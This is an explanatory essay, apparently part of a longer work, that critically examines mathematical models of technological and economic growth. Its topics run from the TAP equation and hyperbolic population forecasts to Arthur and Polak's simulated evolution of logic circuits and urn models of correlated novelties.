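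Andrecut then spread the boom-and-bust version over a grid of 256 by 256 cells and let items and resources diffuse between neighbouring cells. Waves of innovation moved outwards from a small square in the middle, consuming resources. The grid's edges wrap around, so the waves eventually ran into each other and broke up into irregular patches of high and low activity. Diffusion is an odd way to represent the spread of technology, because it leaves less of a substance in the cell it came from, whereas a village that teaches its neighbours to make pots still knows how to make them.

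The scarce resource could also be people. Cortês and colleagues suggest a "logistic TAP equation" in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions a society can generate and test, but they leave it for future work. They base the idea on the logistic equation of population biology, which subtracts a term proportional to the square of the population. Copying that term wouldn't contain the growth, because the number of combinations of all sizes eventually outgrows any multiple of the square. A limit on testing has to cap the number of combinations people try, as several economic models do.

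Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, make a society's search depend on the resources its technology produces. They represent the technology as one string of zeros and ones and the society's needs and problems as another. The closer the match between the strings, the more resources the society gains, and longer strings of needs offer larger gains. A poor match loses the society more resources as the technology grows more complex. The resources determine how many random changes to the two strings the society can try in each generation. Some changes take effect only if they improve the match, while others take effect regardless.

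About 98 percent of Winters and Charbonneau's runs ended because resources ran out. That figure covers all the settings they tried, including some under which no society could survive, so it is not an estimate of how often real societies fail. Even under the most favourable setting, only about 11 percent of runs lasted the full 10,000 generations. Sustained growth required strong selection for a better match and some random change, without which many societies remained at very simple technology.

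Growth accelerated in some of the successful runs, but it could not become hyperbolic. The number of changes per generation never exceeds the length of the string of needs, and each change adds at most one digit to the string. The string can therefore at most double in a generation, so it cannot grow faster than exponentially.

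## The industrial revolution as a combinatorial explosion

For most of recorded history, ordinary people lived about as poorly as their ancestors had. Around 1800, incomes in Britain began to rise and kept rising, and much of the world followed. Koppl and colleagues explain this with the TAP equation. People have altered and combined goods since at least the first composite tools, such as a stone blade on a wooden shaft, about 300,000 years ago. Koppl and colleagues argue that this process has stayed the same and was certain to produce a long plateau and then an explosion.

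They call this explanation deflationary because it doesn't need the special causes other scholars have proposed, such as Calvinism, England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 or a new respect for merchants. They think the takeoff could have happened in another century or on another continent. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) take the same position and call the explosion inevitable once the process had begun.

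### From goods to output

The TAP equation gives a number of goods, but the historical record is in dollars. Koppl and colleagues connect the two with a standard formula from growth economics:

Y = M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is the world's yearly output, M is the number of kinds of goods, K is the stock of capital such as machines and buildings, and L is the population. Each year, people save a quarter of output, which adds to capital, and 6 percent of capital wears out. If capital and population stay constant, doubling the number of kinds of goods doubles output.

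Koppl and colleagues argue that every new good raises total output, because people make a new good only if it is worth more than whatever they give up to make it. This argument doesn't establish how much output rises. Diamond objects that output can rise without any gain in variety. The assembly line allowed Henry Ford to make huge numbers of a single standard car, and one iPhone replaced Diamond's phone, camera and music player. In the formula, M, the number of goods, takes the place of the general productivity term that economists usually use, so a good fit to output can't show that productivity follows the number of goods.

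Koppl and colleagues describe in words how extra output mostly fed more people before 1800, and how output then began to grow faster than population could. But their equations don't include births or deaths, so the model takes population from historical estimates instead of calculating how it responds to output.

### What the calibration implies

The simulation begins in AD 1 with 170 million people, a world output of 183 billion dollars (at 2011 prices) and either 50 or 88 kinds of goods. Combinations have at most four parts. The 2023 book interprets the coefficients more concretely. A certain share of combinations is plausible enough to try, and each plausible one has about a 0.0006 chance of yielding a new good. With 50 goods, about 470 combinations are plausible, and they produce 0.28 new goods per period.

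If a period is one year, these values produce an explosion far too early, with the number of goods passing a billion before AD 70. For the explosion to come in modern times, a period has to last about 30 years, or the chance of success has to be about 30 times smaller. Koppl and colleagues do describe the time axis of one graph as "scaled". Rescaling time doesn't change the shape of the curve, but it means 0.0006 is not an estimate of how often inventors succeed in a year. Diamond asks whether any evidence supports the value besides its good fit, and the 2018 paper offers none.

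The starting number of goods has a similar problem. With 50 goods in AD 1, the output formula implies a capital stock worth about nine years of output. Wear would then destroy more capital each year than saving could replace. Koppl and colleagues did not want capital to shrink while output grew, so they also ran the model with 50 goods and no wear, and with 88 goods and the usual wear. Nobody counted the goods of the Roman world, but its smiths, surgeons and shipbuilders alone must have used far more than 88 kinds of tool.

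The number of goods in the model even depends on the currency unit. If output and capital are in cents instead of dollars, the same formula gives about 1,100 goods in AD 1 instead of 50, or 1,900 instead of 88. A constant in front of M would fix this and would allow thousands of goods in AD 1. Without it, the model also has far too few goods today. World output per head rose about 13.5-fold between AD 1 and 2015. If capital keeps pace with output, that takes only a 5.7-fold increase in goods, to about 280 or 500, which is fewer than a corner shop stocks.

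### Population and the shape of the curve

Total output rose roughly 580-fold over the same period, as population grew 43-fold and output per head grew 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 60 percent of the growth. Before 1800 it accounts for nearly all of it, because output per head hardly changed. A good match to total output in those centuries is therefore mostly a match between the population estimates and themselves.

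Output per head is a better test. When combinations have at most four parts, the number of goods soon grows at a rate proportional to its fourth power. If capital keeps pace with output, output per head is then proportional to 1/√(1 − t/t*), where t is the time since AD 1 and t* is the time from AD 1 to the blow-up. The 13.5-fold rise by 2015 requires the blow-up to come in about 2026, and that date determines the rest of the curve.

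| Year | Output per head (AD 1 = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1.4 | 0.05% |
| 1500 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1800 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 1950 | 5.2 | 0.7% |
| 1990 | 7.5 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 13.5 | 4.5% |

This curve rises too early for a hockey stick. It triples incomes by 1800, whereas the estimates Koppl and colleagues cite show incomes fluctuating without a lasting rise until the 19th century. The discrepancy would barely be visible on a graph of total output from AD 1 to 2015, because everything before 1800 lies close to the bottom.

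After 1950 the curve fails in a different way. Output per head in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since then, with no lasting acceleration, and world growth per head in the 2010s was far below 4.5 percent. Koppl and colleagues accept that their model has no steady growth rate. In passages of the book that Diamond quotes, they answer that a singularity would be a "regime change", the point at which the model stops applying. That may be a sensible way to interpret an infinity, but it doesn't explain the seventy years before the singularity, when growth should already have been speeding up.

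A smooth explosion also has no natural starting date. Koppl and colleagues put the takeoff around 1800 in the 2018 paper and about 250 years ago in the book, while Steel and colleagues put it at about 1850. Each date is a fair reading of a graph, but the takeoff would appear at a different date if the vertical scale were changed.

### Why Britain?

Diamond mainly objects that the model plays down what individual inventors and entrepreneurs do. As a result, he argues, it can't explain where growth happened. In the year 1000, China had more technology and many more people than England, so it also had more combinations to try. Eighteenth-century France had a larger population than Britain and science at least as good. North and South Korea had the same history and technology until 1945, but only the South grew rich.

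Koppl and colleagues reply that the place and time of the industrial revolution were largely accidental. How much chance could matter depends on the number of goods. Suppose two regions start with the same goods and run the random version of the process separately, with growth by the fourth power. The standard deviation of the time to explosion is then about √(9/(7n)) of the mean, where n is the starting number of goods. For a mean wait of 2,000 years, that is about 300 years with 50 goods (16 percent) and 30 years with 5,000 (1.6 percent). Chance could plausibly have put Britain centuries ahead of China only if both had started with a few dozen goods.

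Small differences in the success rate have much larger effects. The wait before takeoff is inversely proportional to that rate, so a society where attempts succeed 10 percent less often would take off about 220 years later. Koppl and colleagues treat predation as a lower success rate. They retell a story from Petronius in which a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed so that the invention won't make gold worthless.

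They reply to such cases that even a low success rate ends in takeoff, so they can still claim that a takeoff had to come. But whatever raised the success rate in Britain is a cause of the British takeoff, so explaining when and where takeoff happened still requires the historians' theories that the model was supposed to undercut. The book partly accepts this, acknowledging that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China. *Institutional diversity and innovative recombination* goes further and argues that institutions affect both how often people recombine things and which combinations they make.

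Wilson (2025), in *On explaining why the (human) world is rich*, points out that economic historians ask how people became rich, while the book is meant to explain the shape of the curve. On that reading, the theories can all be true at once. The word "deflationary" is a problem because it implies that answering one question makes the other unnecessary.

Historians' answers differ widely. Douglass North stressed secure property rights. Justin Yifu Lin argued that China's civil service examinations drew ambitious people away from invention and business. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argued that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. This fits early steam engines well, since they wasted enormous amounts of fuel. Allen's critics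 dispute how high British wages were. In *How the World Became Rich* (2022), Koyama and Rubin find part of the answer in each of several kinds of theory, including those based on geography, politics and culture.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises knowledge. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) describes his best-known finding as how scientific insight and technical know-how combined during the Industrial Revolution. People who understand why something works waste fewer attempts, so the success coefficients in the TAP equation rise over time, whereas Koppl and colleagues hold them constant.

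Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, make a related criticism. In the equation, the share of combinations that are plausible depends only on how many parts they have, so three random objects count as much as three parts that belong together. The Wright brothers narrowed their search by working out what was wrong with the existing data and testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Felin and Singell accept the combinatorial account over long periods and see this kind of search as an addition to it. But if people's ability to choose combinations improved sharply during the scientific revolution, the process has not stayed the same for 300,000 years.

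### More people, more ideas

An older model produces the same kind of explosion without counting combinations. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population quickly grows to the size that technology can support.

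Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain the result with an example. If population has grown from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have improved enough to feed ten times as many people. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, so the percentage growth rate is ten times higher. A tenfold rate on a tenfold population adds a hundred times as many people per year. This is the square law,

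dN/dt = aN²,

where N is the population and a is a constant. It gives the same hyperbola as combining goods in pairs, so a hyperbolic record can't show whether the number of goods or the number of people drove the growth.

Isolated societies offer a better comparison. When the sea rose at the end of the last ice age, it cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and from one another. Kremer found that by 1500 the regions with more land, and so more people, had more advanced technology. Tasmania, with a population of around 4,000, had even lost the ability to build boats. If the regions started with similar tools, a TAP equation with the same coefficients everywhere would predict similar histories. The evidence therefore favours a model that includes population size, although there are only a handful of cases and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals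 they could domesticate.

Korotayev and Malkov also argue that most of the world can be treated as one system even long before modern transport. Ironworking spread from one end of Eurasia to the other within a few centuries, so an inventor in one region could eventually benefit most of humanity. This spread of knowledge makes it harder to explain why Britain industrialized first using Kremer's model, which does no better than the TAP equation on that question.

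Charles Jones combined population with institutions in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In his model, more people produce more ideas, which make a larger population possible. But his simulations suggest that the most important factor in the move to modern growth was an increase in inventors' share of output. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that Jones's model produces the hockey stick in population, output and income, but they object that it needs many parameters. Their own model has nine and takes population as given.

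Neither Kremer's basic model nor the TAP equation explains why families became smaller as they grew richer. Oded Galor and David Weil made this question central in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), the starting point of unified growth theory. In their model, technical progress raises the value of education, so parents eventually choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Population growth then slows, and more of the gain in output raises incomes. Mokyr (2016), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, calls Galor's 2011 account the most ambitious attempt of its kind. Koppl and colleagues object that such models leave the source of new technology vague and assume fairly modern markets. The first objection is fair, but the theory does explain the slowdown in population growth, which Koppl and colleagues can only observe in the data.

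### The end of the world on a Friday

That slowdown invalidated the best-known forecast based on a hyperbola. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. The curve gave the population as about 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until late 2026. They named Friday, 13 November 2026, as the day the population would become infinite.

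"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" attributes the acceleration of population growth to cooperation. Animals that compete for limited food multiply more slowly as they become more numerous, but people who communicate can act together against nature, so a larger population lowers everyone's risks. Korotayev and Malkov say that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and was really meant to show that the trend would have to break well before 2026. Koppl and colleagues think the prediction of a singularity was sincere, even if the exact day was not.

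The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population on that date would be about 8.3 billion. Its figures for earlier years show how long the curve seemed to fit.

| Mid-year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | United Nations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Twenty years after the forecast, the population was still larger than the curve predicted. The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier, peaking at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declining. By 1990 the curve required growth of 2.7 percent, but actual growth was below 2 percent. Growth had slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of a physical limit, and von Foerster's equation had no term for that choice. The United Nations now expects the population to peak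 at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The curve also fails when extended into the past. Bellina and colleagues note that von Foerster and his colleagues calculated the date at which it gives a population of one, and called it Adam's birth. That date is nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How a good fit can give a bad date

Korotayev and Malkov fitted two kinds of hyperbola to estimates of world population and output from AD 1 to 1973. A simple hyperbola is a constant divided by the time left until the curve becomes infinite, and a quadratic hyperbola is a constant divided by the square of that time. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for.

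| Series | Hyperbola | Year of infinity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simple | 2014 | 0.9991 |
| Population | Quadratic | 2065 | 0.9963 |
| Output | Simple | 1987 | 0.9956 |
| Output | Quadratic | 2005 | 0.9986 |

All four fits have a very high R², but for population the two dates are 51 years apart. The best fit for output puts the "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005. R² is so high partly because the last few values are much larger than the rest, so a curve that matches them can miss the early centuries badly and still score well. The early output figures are also not independent evidence, since scholars build them largely from population estimates and rough assumptions about income.

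Bellina and colleagues derive hyperbolic curves for historical milestones, population and output from different terms of the TAP equation. In their model, milestones come from combinations of every size, which gives a simple hyperbola for the number of milestones per year. Population comes from pairs, which gives a simple hyperbola for the number of people. For output, they assume that growth is proportional to output times population and that population is proportional to the square root of output, which gives a quadratic hyperbola. They criticise earlier writers for treating milestones and population as products of the same process, because the milestone curve describes a rate and the population curve describes a total.

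The distinction is useful, but the mechanisms are doubtful. Bellina and colleagues justify counting pairs by saying that reproduction takes two people. Doubling a population quadruples the number of possible couples, but it only doubles the number of actual couples and births. Kremer's argument about inventors gives the square law a much better basis. Applying the idea to milestones is stranger still, because one list begins with the origin of the Milky Way and includes flowering plants and the internet, and it is hard to say what combining those would mean. People also choose such lists in hindsight and tend to remember more about recent centuries.

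Bellina and colleagues' fit to population gives a singularity in 2084 instead of 2026. The date is later mostly because they made the curve pass through the 2020 population, which followed decades of slowing growth. Even so, the curve predicts that the population will grow by about 120 million in the following year, compared with an actual average of about 75 million. They call this agreement, but the prediction is 60 percent too high.

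Bellina and colleagues get a date of 2048 for output. Their figure for world output in 2018, 3.4 million billion dollars, is about thirty times too large. It is close to the sum of output *per head* across the 169 countries in their database, at an average of some 20,000 dollars, so they may have summed the wrong column. If so, part of the rise in their curve would reflect more countries entering the database over the centuries. They warn against relying on any of these dates.

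In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman tried to account for the uncertainty by adding random shocks to a hyperbolic equation. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product, the total output of all economies, going back to 10,000 BC. The model produces a range of possible futures, and the median date at which output explodes to infinity is 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, since feedback that magnifies growth can also magnify a decline. He didn't expect output to become infinite in reality.

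Adding random shocks to a growth model can't make up for poor data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to establish a smooth hyperbola. A few long periods of roughly exponential growth, separated by jumps such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, fit the record about as well. If growth came in jumps, each may have had its own cause, and the size of the economy beforehand wouldn't help much in predicting when the next one will come.

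## Simulated evolution of logic circuits from a single gate

The models so far either assume that a certain share of combinations succeeds or fit that share to the growth they are meant to explain. The historical record doesn't show the true share, because few people write down their failed attempts, but a computer can test every attempt. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak did this with electronic circuits. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), their program started with a single simple part and combined it into circuits that add numbers.

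### Gates, truth tables and adders

A logic gate is a tiny circuit whose inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1. The NAND gate ("not and") has two inputs and one output, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. A truth table lists a circuit's outputs for every possible set of inputs. It fully describes what the circuit does, regardless of how it works inside.

| x | y | x NAND y | x AND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
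| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest circuit to build from NAND is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. It takes one NAND gate with the same signal going to both inputs, because NAND outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 when both are 0. AND takes two gates. The first computes x NAND y, which is the opposite of AND, and the second reverses it. OR takes three, two to reverse x and y and a third to combine the results. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) gives the same recipe for OR and the general rule that every logical function can be built from NAND gates alone.

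Arithmetic takes more gates. Computers add binary numbers column by column, as children learn to do with decimal numbers. Each column has two digits to add, and every column after the first may also have a carry from the one before. A full adder handles one such column, taking three binary digits, or bits, and producing a sum digit and a new carry. A 4-bit adder adds two four-bit numbers and can be built by chaining single-column adders together.

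### How the program invents

Arthur and Polak gave their program 87 goals, each a logic function to build. The easiest was NOT, and the hardest included adding two 8-bit numbers and computing AND, OR and similar functions of 15 inputs. At each step the program picked between 2 and 12 parts and wired them together at random, without loops. Half of its picks came from a pool of the NAND gate and every circuit that exactly met a goal. Nearly all the others came from a store of circuits that were only partly right.

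When the program joins two parts, all inputs of the first part stay open to the outside. Each input of the second part has a 20 percent chance of staying open, and otherwise connects to a random output of the first. Joining two NAND gates produces an AND circuit when both inputs of the second gate connect to the output of the first, which happens 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

The program then compares the new circuit's truth table with those of the goals and counts the wrong entries. It keeps the circuit if, for at least one goal, no existing circuit comes closer. For example, one stored circuit added 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong, and the program later built a correct adder by attaching parts that fixed the error. If a new circuit does the same job as an old one with fewer parts, the program replaces the old one with it everywhere. Each circuit it keeps becomes a sealed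 unit, like a chip, for use in later steps.

A step can include many tests because it ends only when the program finds something useful or reaches a limit on the number of combinations tried. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur says a run of a quarter of a million steps took 20 hours.

### Results

The most complex circuits that appeared within 250,000 steps included a 4-bit adder, a circuit that checks whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and AND and OR circuits with eight inputs. No single run produced all of them. Arthur and Polak then cut the list to 13 goals that they considered useful for building adders. With this shorter list, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, whereas some runs with the broader list had needed more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder.

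When they removed just the full adder from the short list, the program didn't find a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

Arthur and Polak compare these results with the number of possible functions. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows in its truth table. With m outputs, each row can have 2ᵐ different entries, so there are (2ᵐ)^(2ⁿ) possible truth tables.

| Circuit | Inputs | Outputs | Possible truth tables |
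|---|---|---|---|
| Full adder | 3 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2-bit adder | 4 | 3 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit adder | 8 | 5 | about 10³⁸⁵ |
| 8-bit adder | 16 | 9 | more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ |

Arthur's book calls 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ the number of possible circuits, but it is the number of possible functions, and many different circuits can compute the same function. An adder is also much easier to find than this figure suggests, because random wiring is more likely to produce functions that need few gates, such as addition. The usual design for an 8-bit adder takes 68 NAND gates, five for the first column and nine for each of the others. There are fewer than 10²⁵⁰ ways to wire 68 gates. A blind search through them would still be hopeless, but it would never come across most of the 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions, because nearly all of them need far larger circuits.

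### What a stepping stone saves

In *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, Brian Potter (2026) attributes the program's success to combining a few working modules at a time, which rules out most of the unpromising branches of the search. The wiring rule makes it possible to estimate how much searching this avoids.

A 2-bit adder can be built from a 1-bit adder for the first column and a full adder for the second. Suppose the program has both and joins them in that order. One of the full adder's three inputs must take the carry from the first column, and the other two must stay open. The chance of this is 3 × (0.8 × 1/2) × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4.8 percent. If the pool of gates and solved goals has ten members, the program picks these two parts in the right order about once in 400 tries. So roughly one in 8,000 random joinings of two parts gives a 2-bit adder.

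Building the same adder gate by gate takes 14 NANDs, which can be wired in more than 10²⁷ ways. Many of these are the same circuit with its gates listed in a different order, but even allowing for that, a random wiring has less than one chance in a hundred billion of matching this design. Without a full adder to build on, the program can do better than random wiring because it also keeps partly correct circuits, but in Arthur and Polak's test it still didn't produce the adder.

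Once the program has a 2-bit adder, it can build a 3-bit adder nearly as easily by adding another full adder. The chance of the right connection falls only from 4.8 to 3.2 percent. This explains why inventions arrive in clusters. Arthur describes a full adder that might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. Similarly, OR circuits with three, four and five inputs soon follow the first OR.

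The estimate also suggests why a long list of goals slows the program down. If the pool has 50 members instead of 10, the program picks any particular pair one twenty-fifth as often. A large library contains more useful parts, but the program has to find the right ones among the rest.

### Where the goals come from

Arthur and Polak supplied the stepping stones themselves, as a fixed list of goals. They would have preferred goals that arose from the needs of simulated users, but they used a list for simplicity. They knew that adders are useful and which smaller functions lead to them.

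The program may have had more guidance than the list suggests. In an MIT master's thesis, *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation*, Harsh (2011) reran the original code and confirmed that it could build complex circuits. His version had 16 goals in order of difficulty, and by default the program worked on only the next three unsolved ones. When Harsh removed this limit, the program started on more goals early but finished fewer of them.

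Harsh also tested the value of partly correct circuits. When the program frequently deleted those it wasn't using, it did much worse. When it could build only with NAND gates and exact solutions, it failed to complete even some fairly simple goals. Harsh shows one typical run for each change, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, they suggest that the program relies heavily on keeping circuits that don't work yet, whereas a real workshop has to pay to keep unfinished work.

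The targets also have to be regular. An adder repeats the same small circuit in every column, so the solution to a small problem is most of the solution to a larger one. When Arthur and Polak set random truth tables as targets, the program often couldn't produce them. It also did worse when they kept the useful final goals but replaced the intermediate ones with random truth tables of the same size. An intermediate goal therefore helps only if its solution is useful as part of a later circuit.

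Arthur draws a parallel with radar, which might not have developed without radio and a demand for radio communication. The example is plausible, because people paid for radio long before anyone could use it to find aircraft. But it doesn't show that every possible technology has a series of useful predecessors. A technology that is useful only when all of its parts are ready may not be found for a very long time, however many combinations exist.

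Biologists had already found a similar effect in evolving computer programs. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues let small programs copy themselves with random errors. Programs that performed logic functions received extra computing time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest function, EQU, checks whether pairs of bits are equal. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also brought extra time, and in none of 50 when only EQU did.

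In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, however, no single intermediate function was essential, because populations could reach EQU by several routes. Arthur and Polak's adders depended much more on one goal, probably because any circuit that adds long numbers has to deal with carries. A missing stepping stone thus matters less when there are more routes around it.

Harsh also tried the circuit problem with genetic programming, which evolves a population of candidate designs by mixing and altering them. With 1,000 candidates and 250 generations, it never produced a full adder. Harsh mainly blames the lack of a library. Without one, a successful circuit existed only inside one candidate, and the method rarely copied it whole into another. But similar problems have often required populations of hundreds of thousands or more, and Harsh also represented the circuits more restrictively than Arthur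 and Polak had. His failure is therefore weak evidence that reuse made the difference. The runs in which he restricted the original program's library are better evidence.

### Avalanches of obsolete circuits

A new circuit can make old ones useless, even ones that do a different job. Suppose circuit A is used only as a part of circuit B. If the program finds a more efficient way to do B's job without A, it drops A, and A's own parts may then become useless too. Arthur and Polak compare these collapses to Schumpeter's "gales of destruction", in which new products ruin whole trades. The number of circuits in use therefore sometimes falls, although the number ever invented keeps rising.

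The order of invention also matters for a while. In some runs the program found implication ("if x, then y") before the simpler NOT, and used it in dozens of other circuits. Its use then declined as the program found NOT and other more efficient parts. A few parts had many uses and most had hardly any, whereas all items in the TAP equation are alike.

Over 20 runs, avalanche sizes roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of size divided the frequency by about the same factor. Physicists find the same pattern in models of sandpiles. As grains fall one by one, the pile becomes steep enough that the next grain may move a few others or set off a landslide. Physicists call this self-organized criticality because the pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it. Arthur and Polak take their avalanches as a sign that technology may behave the same way.

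The evidence for this is weak. The network was always small, so Arthur and Polak's plot covers avalanches of fewer than 100 circuits, and several other curves can look like a power law over such a short range. They acknowledge the short range and call the plot "suggestive", but in their conclusion they write of "a strong indication". Even a clear power law wouldn't be conclusive, since it can arise in other ways, for example because a few parts are used in far more circuits than the rest. A better test would be to run much larger networks and see whether the largest avalanches grow with network size, as they do in sandpiles.

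### Bursts without an explosion

Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, followed by "miniature 'Cambrian explosions'", named after the period when many animal groups first appeared. These bursts differ from the explosion in the TAP equation. Each results from a particular key part and ends when the program has used up that part's easy extensions.

Harsh looked for accelerating progress, since many real technologies improve exponentially, but found a slowdown. The program made quick progress on a new goal at first and then often got stuck, and its overall progress also slowed. Progress still slowed when circuits with more outputs were given more weight. Harsh measured how correct the circuits were, and a circuit can't be more than 100 percent correct, so with 16 goals, progress had to level off eventually. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that technology without a fixed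 list of goals would slow too.

Arthur and Polak's program, like a workshop with a fixed testing capacity, gains little from having more possible combinations. Going from 30 parts to 300 multiplies the number of possible sets of 12 parts by about ten trillion, but nearly all the additional sets go untried. The program also has fewer goals left as it meets them, and the remaining ones are harder.

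Allowing larger combinations can only speed up growth in the TAP equation, but it didn't always help in Harsh's program. He got his best run when he raised the limit from 12 parts to 24, but with a limit of 100 the program did worse than expected. Most random assemblies of that size are probably useless, and testing them leaves less time for smaller ones.

More testing helps. In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) had one, two, four or eight simulated inventors work at the same time and share all the circuits they kept. They ran each group size 20 times, with 16 goals and up to 100,000 trials per run.

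| Inventors | Runs that met all 16 goals | Most attempts possible per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 | 400,000 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 | 800,000 |

The number of inventors seems to matter little when groups make the same number of attempts. Larger groups look much more capable because each inventor makes one attempt per trial, so they made many more attempts. By 400,000 attempts, 10 of the 20 eight-person groups had finished, about the same share as the groups of four. A memory error stopped one of the four-person runs.

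The number of inventions rose in repeated S-curves, each a burst followed by a plateau, much as Arthur had described. Suyama and Sato noticed this pattern only after the runs, so they treat it as open to debate. They also found that larger groups produced somewhat fewer inventions than their number of attempts would suggest, and they point to a bottleneck at the start, when everyone has to wait for the same simple circuits.

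The number of inventors stayed the same in all these runs, however good their circuits became. The experiments leave out the feedback between technology and population in Kremer's model, so even with an endless list of goals, they would lack a growing number of attempts to drive explosive growth.

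## Urn models in which one novelty opens the way to others

In Arthur and Polak's program, progress depended more on the number of attempts than on the number of possible combinations. In urn models, attempts can be counted directly because each one is a draw of a ball from an urn. The ball's colour stands for a word, a song, a web page or an invention. The models describe how often a draw produces something new and how each novelty makes others possible.

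### From Pólya's urn to triggering

The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that holds balls of several colours. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a fixed number of balls of the same colour. Colours that come up early therefore become more likely to come up again. But the set of colours never changes, so an urn that starts with ten colours can produce at most ten novelties.

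Loreto and colleagues review several models that keep producing novelties. In 1984 Fred Hoppe devised an urn containing one black ball, and drawing that ball adds a ball of a new colour. As coloured balls accumulate, the black ball is drawn less often, so new colours become very rare. If every ball is equally likely to be drawn, a million draws produce only about 14 colours on average. Herbert Simon's 1955 model of text produces too many new words. Every word has the same chance of being new, so the number of distinct words grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in real texts it grows more slowly. Neither model includes a way for one novelty to help bring about another.

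Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, added that link. Their urn with triggering starts with N₀ balls, each of a different colour, and has three rules:

1. Draw a ball at random and note its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ (rho) more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls (ν is the Greek letter nu), each of a colour that is not yet in the urn.

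The third rule is the triggering. The colours drawn so far correspond to Kauffman's "actual", and the colours in the urn that nobody has drawn yet are the adjacent possible. Suppose the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 4 and ν = 2. Six draws might go like this:

| Draw | Chance of a new colour | Colour drawn | Colours added | Balls afterwards | Undrawn colours afterwards |
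|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/3 | red (new) | orange, pink, grey | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5/10 | red | none | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 5/14 | pink (new) | white, black, brown | 21 | 7 |
| 4 | 7/21 | red | none | 25 | 7 |
| 5 | 7/25 | black (new) | violet, gold, silver | 32 | 9 |
| 6 | 9/32 | pink | none | 36 | 9 |

Black could enter the urn only after pink, and pink only after red, so black was two steps away at the start. The number of undrawn colours tripled from three to nine, but the chance of drawing a new colour still fell from certainty to one in four (9/36), because the number of red, pink and black balls grew even faster.

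### How fast new colours appear

Let D be the number of distinct colours after t draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, a net gain of ν, so there are N₀ + νD undrawn balls. Every draw adds ρ balls and every novelty adds another ν + 1, so there are N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in all. The chance that the next draw is new is the first number divided by the second. Treating D as a smooth quantity gives

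dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt).

After many draws N₀ no longer matters, and the outcome depends on whether ν or ρ is larger.

If ν is smaller than ρ, D becomes small compared with t, so the term (ν + 1)D can also be neglected. This leaves dD/dt = (ν/ρ) × D/t. A one percent increase in draws then increases the number of colours by ν/ρ percent, so D grows as t^(ν/ρ).

If ν is larger than ρ, a constant share c of draws is new, however long the drawing continues. Putting D = ct into the equation gives c = (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). With ν = 4 and ρ = 2, for example, two in five draws are new.

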